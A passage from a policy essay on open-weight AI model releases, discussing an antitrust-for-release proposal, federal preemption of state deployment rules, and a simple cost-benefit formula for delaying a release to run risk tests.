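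The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that the government give leading American laboratories the antitrust protection they want so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would make the supply of open models more predictable than voluntary releases do. The evaluators would need real independence, though, because a laboratory that could lose its legal protection by missing a release would have a strong reason to want its models to pass.

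### Why deployment rules leave a decision at release

Deployment rules have the clear advantage that they can take account of what a model is for. FedScoop describes a draft federal bill that would let states write such rules but prevent them from regulating the development of frontier models. If Congress passed the bill without creating a federal pre-release test, nobody would have authority over the release of models.

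Deployment rules bind only people who obey them or whom regulators can find. A criminal running altered weights at home is already breaking the law. Better deployment also can't undo a release, so someone still has to decide whether to publish a model's weights, even if the decision is to publish everything.

The decision depends partly on what a delay would achieve. Let p be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, d the chance that further testing would find it, m the share of the resulting harm that withholding the model would prevent, H the size of that harm, and b the benefit lost by waiting. A delay for testing is worthwhile if

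p × d × m × H > b

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, testing would find it half the time, and withholding the model would prevent 30% of the harm. Delaying the release is then worthwhile only if the harm would be more than about 333 times the benefit lost by waiting. A model that could help start a pandemic might easily meet that threshold, but one that can help with ordinary fraud might not.

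Deployment affects this calculation. Better defences reduce H, and the availability of similar models elsewhere reduces m. A rule that covers every competitor raises m again, which is the best argument for common tests. No American rule can bind Moonshot in this way unless China agrees to something similar.
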